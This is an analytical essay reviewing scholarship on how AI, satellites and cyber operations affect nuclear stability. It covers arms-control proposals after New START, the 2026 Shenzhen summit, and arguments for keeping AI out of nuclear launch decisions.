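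Even with adequate coverage, the software would still have to recognise a launcher whose owner is trying to hide it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary goods lorry from the outside. It could not have been distinguished from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads in even the sharpest satellite image. Fetter and Sankaran add that countries may not rehearse all their tricks in peacetime. An attacker would then have little basis for trusting its software when it attacked.

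Chyba thought the system could be destabilising even if it worked badly, because the countries under surveillance would have to plan for the possibility that it worked well. As Acton points out, a government generally can't tell whether its camouflage has succeeded until someone attacks. American assurances might not help much. The 2019 US missile defence review said that American defences must deal with advanced Russian and Chinese missiles as well as those of North Korea and Iran, and Chyba thought this had probably led Russia and China to expect similar changes of purpose.

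However, destroying the mobile launchers would not by itself disarm either country. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that an attacker would also have to destroy the missile submarines and prevent a launch on warning at the same time. A government confident in its submarines and warning system might therefore tolerate some tracking of its mobile launchers, but one that already doubted either would find that harder.

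Some responses would be safer than others. Decoy launchers would calm a crisis by making a first strike harder, but they would also make missiles harder to count under a treaty. Jamming, blinding or hacking the satellites could protect the launchers too, but the United States might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Russia or China might decide that its launchers could no longer survive and plan to fire them on warning of an attack, in which case a false alarm could lead to a launch.

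The danger grows when several technologies are used together. Hypersonic gliders could hit a launcher before it moved, and cyber or anti-satellite weapons could disrupt the surveillance. In a conventional war, both sides might use all of these for ordinary military reasons. They might also act faster because of AI and come to rely on its judgments. Chyba called the combination a "dangerous brew" because it comes close to meeting both conditions for a normal accident.

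Chyba could not imagine a plausible inspection regime for a treaty on AI itself, because companies drive much of its development, it has uses throughout society, and governments can keep military advances secret. Satellites are much easier to monitor, and he suggested limiting their number. That idea now looks weaker than his view of AI, because the limit would have to accommodate more than 11,000 Starlinks. Fetter and Sankaran also note that commercial satellites can carry small military sensors, so a count would not reveal what each satellite does. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, proposed restricting particular uses instead, such as swarm attacks by autonomous weapons on missile submarines and mobile missiles.

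### Spying that looks like an attack

Hacking offers another way to find a mobile missile. If a military tracks its own launchers by computer, an intruder might be able to read off their positions. Acton lists six features that set cyber operations apart from other ways of spying on or attacking nuclear forces:

- They can obtain information that nothing else can, perhaps including continuous data on an adversary's forces.
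- They can feed leaders false information. The Stuxnet virus, reportedly an American and Israeli creation, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators reassuring readings.
- They can spread to computers that the attacker never meant to touch, and planners can't usually test for this in advance.
- States may plant malicious software in peacetime and leave it dormant for a future war.
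- They are easier to conceal than other attacks, so leaders may approve them more readily.
- Their victims struggle to tell spying from attack.

The last of these is central to his argument. Working out what a piece of malicious software does takes time, and a crisis may move faster. Even if the victim finds that the software can only collect information, the intruder could use the same security hole to insert something destructive. An intruder that only wanted information might use it to aim a counterforce strike. Discovering the software also proves that some of the victim's defences have failed.

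The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that his colleagues assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Acton relies more on reasoning than on cases in which hacking brought countries close to nuclear war. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Cunningham examined American and Chinese leaders' views and cyber practices, and concluded only that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed". According to Trinkunas and Lin, the US government has since acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026. Neither Iran nor Venezuela has nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from those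 operations about how China or Russia would react.

One of Acton's remedies, which would also help against satellites and AI, is for a military to stop tracking its own mobile launchers once they have dispersed. The United States already does something similar with its missile submarines. Only their crews know where they are on patrol, so a hacker on shore can't steal their locations.

### Does it matter who has the technology?

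Trinkunas and Lin, who adopted Chyba's definition of new technology, share much of his pessimism and give more attention to psychology, especially the mental shortcuts that people take under time pressure. They also consider how new technology might help defenders. For example, a country could corrupt the training data for an enemy's AI to make the enemy doubt that it had found every launcher. That might deter an attack, but an enemy that discovered the tampering during a crisis could see it as the kind of interference that worried Chyba.

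Kroenig (2021) makes a more basic challenge in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, though he argues against the wider literature and does not cite Chyba. He thinks scholars pay too much attention to weapons and too little to who owns them. In his view, the United States and its allies want to preserve the existing international order, so new technology in their hands will probably reinforce stability. He thinks Russia and China want to change that order, and that an advantage might tempt them to attack a neighbour. He would therefore keep the American lead and deny the technology to both rivals.

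Kroenig also doubts that fear of losing its nuclear weapons would drive a government to use them, since starting a nuclear war would be the most dangerous of its choices in a crisis. This is a serious objection to the simplest "use them or lose them" scenarios, but a weaker one to Chyba's cases of error, in which leaders believe that a nuclear attack has already begun. Acton, too, thought a frightened government would be more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to make its opponent back down than to attempt a disarming strike.

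The main disagreement is over whose view of American intentions matters. Kroenig finds it extremely hard to imagine the United States using a technological advantage to attack Russia or China, but Chyba's argument depends on what Chinese planners believe, and they may not share Kroenig's confidence. Kroenig also expects that the United States might fight to defend Taiwan or an ally in Europe. In such a war, American satellites would look for Chinese or Russian launchers no matter who started it, and peaceful American intentions beforehand would offer little reassurance.

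Kroenig identifies a danger that Chyba's questions can miss. A technology that only made it easier to invade Taiwan might pose little direct threat to nuclear forces, yet it could lead to a war that involved them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also fits Kroenig's view that political aims matter more than technology. But he also warns that rapid shifts in the balance of power can lead to war, and his own policy could cause such a shift by giving the United States a sudden lead.

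Chyba recognised that some supporters of a new technology want an advantage, or eventual primacy, more than they want near-term stability. He asked them to weigh the consequences for stability anyway, but his eleven questions don't produce a score or determine how much those consequences should count. For instance, disguising missile launchers as lorries makes a first strike harder but also makes it almost impossible to count the launchers for a treaty, so two analysts could agree on all eleven answers and still disagree about whether China should do it.

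## Reducing nuclear risk without treaties and keeping AI out of launch decisions

Chyba and Legvold close the *Daedalus* issue with seven recommendations. The first four in the table had broad, though not universal, support among the contributors. The last three came from one or a few authors, and the editors endorsed them.

| Recommendation | Support | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
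| Extend New START to 2026 and use the time to negotiate a successor | Broad | Extended, but no successor |
| If treaties prove impossible, make politically binding US-Russian agreements instead | Broad | Russia offered one and the United States declined |
| Hold US-Russian-Chinese talks on what each side finds most threatening | Broad | The three leaders have promised talks but set no date |
| Seek three-way political agreements to restrain arms build-ups and destabilising technologies | Broad | None, though the US and China made a joint statement on AI in 2024 |
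| Make American warning, command and communications systems more resilient | Editors | Under way |
| Keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Editors | Several official commitments, none of them a treaty |
| Stop treating deterrence and disarmament as opposing causes | Editors | Little progress |

### Why governments wanted arms control

Several of these recommendations are meant to preserve the benefits of arms control after the treaties are gone, though the contributors did not entirely agree on what those benefits were.

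In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) emphasised safety. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences, eventually to one site each with 100 interceptors. Each government could then be confident its own missiles would get through, so it had less reason to build more. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed weapons that could have hit Moscow or European capitals with almost no warning, so leaders had longer to check an alarm. It was also the first such treaty to let each side inspect the other's sites.

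Wolfsthal acknowledged failures too. The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and warhead numbers grew enormously. He thought people might one day see New START's failure to cover hypersonic gliders the same way.

According to Chyba and Legvold, Cameron argued in his essay that the superpowers used arms control to preserve their dominance, partly by restricting their own allies' military options. The editors add that both superpowers valued the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests as a barrier to a German bomb.

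Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different approaches to China. Patient discussion might eventually bring China in if arms control depends mainly on a shared idea of stability. But if arms control was also a way for two powers to keep their dominance, a rising third power will want something in return for accepting limits. The editors concluded that arms control has a future only if leaders think it both makes the world safer and serves their wider political aims.

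### What New START provided

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, and it took effect in 2011, which is the date the editors use. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the real totals could be higher.

Brooks (2020), in *The End of Arms Control?*, examined what the United States and Russia would lose without New START. Brooks, the chief American negotiator of the 1991 START treaty, thought American intelligence could collect most of the information that Russia supplied under New START, but only by taking people and equipment away from other work. The rest could be obtained only through the treaty. Russia learned less from the exchange because American society is more open, but the treaty confirmed Russia's standing as America's equal, which Putin appeared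 to care about. The treaty also let both countries stay roughly level without an arms race.

Brooks still thought a replacement was unlikely. Russia wanted legal limits on American missile defences in Europe, which no plausible US Senate would accept. The Senate wanted the next treaty to cover Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons, but Russia showed no interest in exchanging even modest data about them. Neither government trusted the other to keep its word. The United States had formally accused Russia of breaking several agreements, and Russia had seen the United States abandon the Iran nuclear deal after a change of president.

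Brooks also doubted that treaties do much to prevent deliberate war, which he thought mutual deterrence already made irrational. He worried more about badly managed crises. For example, an American brigade sent to the Baltic states to deter Russia might look to Moscow like preparation to seize Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. He suggested that the United States and Russia exchange lists each year of the satellites whose loss they would interpret as the start of a nuclear attack. He also suggested that a standing group of cyber experts meet every six months, so that its members would already know one another when something went wrong. Neither idea needs a treaty, but none of the Russian experts he spoke to thought an untraditional approach was feasible.

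### Agreements without ratification

An American president can make a politically binding agreement without the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the Senate. The next president can drop it just as easily. Timbie (2020), in *A Way Forward*, offered the issue's most detailed list of such agreements. Timbie had worked on nuclear negotiations at the State Department from the first US-Soviet strategic arms talks to the Iran deal. Most of his commitments would last ten years. They include the following:

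- The United States and Russia would keep to New START's limits for five years and then go about 20 percent lower. The United States could reach 1,250 warheads by, for example, buying 100 new land-based missiles instead of the planned 400.
- The United States, Russia and China would each deploy fewer than 100 nuclear-armed intermediate-range missiles on land.
- Washington and Moscow would exchange their missile defence plans and forgo interceptors in space.
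- They would show each other live information from their early-warning systems, so that each could see that the other was not detecting or launching an attack.
- They would agree on a minimum distance between one country's satellites and the other's.

Each government would use its own satellites and other intelligence, along with exchanges of data and visits, to check compliance. This would be weaker than inspection under New START.

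Timbie tried to address every complaint that Washington or Moscow had raised. That gives both governments a reason to accept his package, but also a great deal to settle at once. Brooks thought the quickest route to a new treaty was to renew New START with modest changes and leave the harder issues to separate talks. Chyba and Legvold said it was unclear how realistic Timbie's proposals were, given Russia's demands, but they wanted governments to explore them vigorously. In December 2020 a team at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where Acton works, published five politically binding proposals of its own.

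Tannenwald (2020), in *Life beyond Arms Control*, wanted a wider code of conduct for all nine nuclear-armed states, which she called a regime of "restraint and responsibility". Restraint would mean commitments that governments make separately but expect others to match. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced matching withdrawals of shorter-range nuclear weapons, and the two countries took about 17,000 out of service. Nobody could verify the reductions, and Timbie called the Soviet and Russian follow-through "problematic", so he proposed adding visits and data exchanges.

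Tannenwald argues that responsible nuclear-armed states limit what they use deterrence for and answer to other countries for the risks they create, such as famine far from the fighting. She rejected the argument that states with small arsenals can stay out of the process. Because China feared that talks would help the United States target Chinese weapons, she suggested discussing doctrine and decision-making but not the weapons' locations.

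Many countries without nuclear weapons had already lost patience. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, though the vote did not oblige them to sign it. The treaty came into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, trace the ban on nuclear weapons to broken promises. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, had agreed on disarmament steps in 1995 and 2000. At the 2005 conference the Bush administration, with support from Russia and France, refused to honour these commitments, arguing in part that a previous government had made them. Campaigners then copied the method behind the landmine ban, in which willing governments negotiate without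 giving the great powers a veto.

Müller and Wunderlich argued that the ban need not damage the older treaty, and thought the outcome depended on whether the ban's supporters and opponents could find common ground. Chyba and Legvold took up this idea in their last recommendation, reasoning that fewer weapons and better communication would serve both deterrence and disarmament. Their approach works for modest steps, but it can't settle whether threatening nuclear retaliation is ever legitimate, which the ban's supporters deny. The two groups of countries have moved further apart since 2020.

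### From the extension to Shenzhen

Joe Biden took office about two weeks before New START was due to expire, and in February 2021 he and Putin extended it for the full five years. Brooks had wanted Washington to ask in return for Russian agreement to deal with shorter-range weapons and new kinds of strategic weapon, but Biden didn't. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, includes one critic's complaint that he had given the extension away "for free". But with so little time left, holding out for concessions might have lost the treaty.

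The extra five years did not produce a successor treaty. American and Russian officials held three meetings on strategic stability before Washington broke off the talks over the invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, although Moscow said it would stay within the treaty's limits. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic, and Russia now also stopped supplying the treaty's regular data. Much of the information Brooks valued was therefore gone three years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

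Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries worked out something new. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned him down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ for *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

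Putin's offer was close to the fallback that the editors had recommended, and it needed neither Senate approval nor agreement on missile defence. Washington objected that China would remain free to build, which is a reasonable concern given China's build-up. But letting the limits lapse did not restrain China, and it removed the only cap on Russia. The United States would have done better to accept the offer for a short period while it approached Beijing, because it could have withdrawn if China kept building.

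Talks with China had also stalled. The United States and China held one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They agreed on no limits or specific measures. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) points out that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the leaders' decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

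Brooks, Timbie and Tannenwald had all wanted leaders to repeat that sentence about nuclear war, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France endorsed it together on 3 January 2022, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine 52 days later.

The promised talks could achieve more if officials use them to explain which actions they would mistake for the start of an attack. But the same five countries have held regular nuclear talks since 2010, and Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says these have produced no tangible results on arms control.

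The one hint of movement in Shenzhen was that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. Earlier that day, Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. By current estimates, that would leave the United States with about 3,000 warheads, roughly five times China's total. If Trump's account is accurate, China has set a condition for stopping its buildup, although a very demanding one.

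A later Academy essay, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, suggested instead that Washington offer to discuss limits on missile interceptors together with limits on missiles that fly more than 500 kilometres. This is more promising than asking China to accept a smaller arsenal without offering anything in return, because American missile defence is one of China's main stated worries.

The United States has done more to follow the advice to make its own systems resilient, because it can do so alone. The military is already spreading its missile-warning sensors over many satellites. Timbie wanted computer networks to get the same attention, and cited Estonia, which strengthened its defences after cyberattacks in 2007 crippled government websites and banks for several weeks.

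### AI and the decision to launch

Chyba and Legvold expected military intelligence to rely increasingly on AI to interpret large amounts of data. They opposed letting AI "enter or creep into" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Two scholars with the US Air Force, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, had argued for nearly the opposite in August 2019. They feared that new Russian weapons, such as the Avangard hypersonic glider and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, would leave the United States too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders. They thought the country might need an AI-based system to do all three, using responses that people had chosen in advance. They acknowledged that it resembled "Dead Hand", the Soviet Union's reported retaliation system.

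They had reason to worry that an enemy might be tempted to attack if it believed it could destroy the American leadership before anyone gave an order. A guaranteed response would remove that temptation.

Chyba replied that automating the American response would create new dangers. Together with fast Russian weapons, it would probably meet both conditions for a normal accident. Choosing the responses in advance doesn't solve this, because the people choosing them would not know the circumstances in which the system would use them, and the system might mistakenly detect an attack.

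Protecting communications and the chain of command would be a safer way to address much of Lowther and McGiffin's concern. Missile submarines can retaliate hours or days after a surprise attack, as long as someone with authority can still reach them, so no person or machine would have to decide within minutes.

It is harder to say where interpreting data ends and deciding begins. Suppose AI classifies each signal from warning satellites as a missile, a fire or reflected sunlight. The editors' wording would count this as interpretation. But a president with only minutes to decide will have little else to go on, so the classification could largely determine the decision.

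In a hypothetical case where the software examines 1,000 ambiguous signals a year and mistakes one harmless signal in 10,000 for an attack, it will raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If real attacks happen once in 1,000 years, about 99 percent of its alarms will be false, even though it is almost always right about individual signals. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train the software on, and Timbie warned that machine learning systems make mistakes when they move from training to real situations.

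Software that ranks a president's options is closer to making the decision. An officer could present them in another order, but a frightened leader with a few minutes left may well take the first. Governments could forbid this use, and a president would lose little because military planners prepare the main options long before a crisis.

Using AI to filter what leaders see is the hardest case, and Timbie singled it out for caution. Modern sensors collect far more data than anyone can read, so it has to be filtered. If AI leaves out a reading that suggests a false alarm, the president won't know it's missing. Timbie accepted that some use of AI in decision-making was inevitable, first to manage the information and later to keep up with adversaries' automated systems. The editors' position is therefore sound on who gives the order, but it doesn't adequately address how AI may shape that order.

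The usual safeguard is to keep a human "in the loop", where nothing happens without a person's approval, or at least "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. Chyba thought this might fail because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's judgment over one's own. When AI has gathered, interpreted and presented all the evidence, people may feel they have no choice but to accept its conclusion.

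Having a human make the launch decision is therefore necessary but not enough. The officer or president also needs evidence that did not pass through the same software, enough time to consider it, and forces that can survive an attack if the decision is to wait. Removing AI altogether would not guarantee better judgment, because tired or frightened people also misread warnings, and good software might catch some of their mistakes.

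Official commitments have moved towards the editors' position. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control.

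Chyba was working in the White House science office when Biden and Xi made their statement, though that alone is no evidence that he or the project influenced it.

The three leaders added nothing on this subject to their Shenzhen declaration. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but he was speaking of AI in general. The word "informing" in the 2022 review comes closer than anything else in the American and Chinese commitments to covering software that classifies warnings or filters what a president sees. The Biden-Xi statement concerns only the final decision, so either government could let AI do most of the work leading up to that decision and still keep its word.
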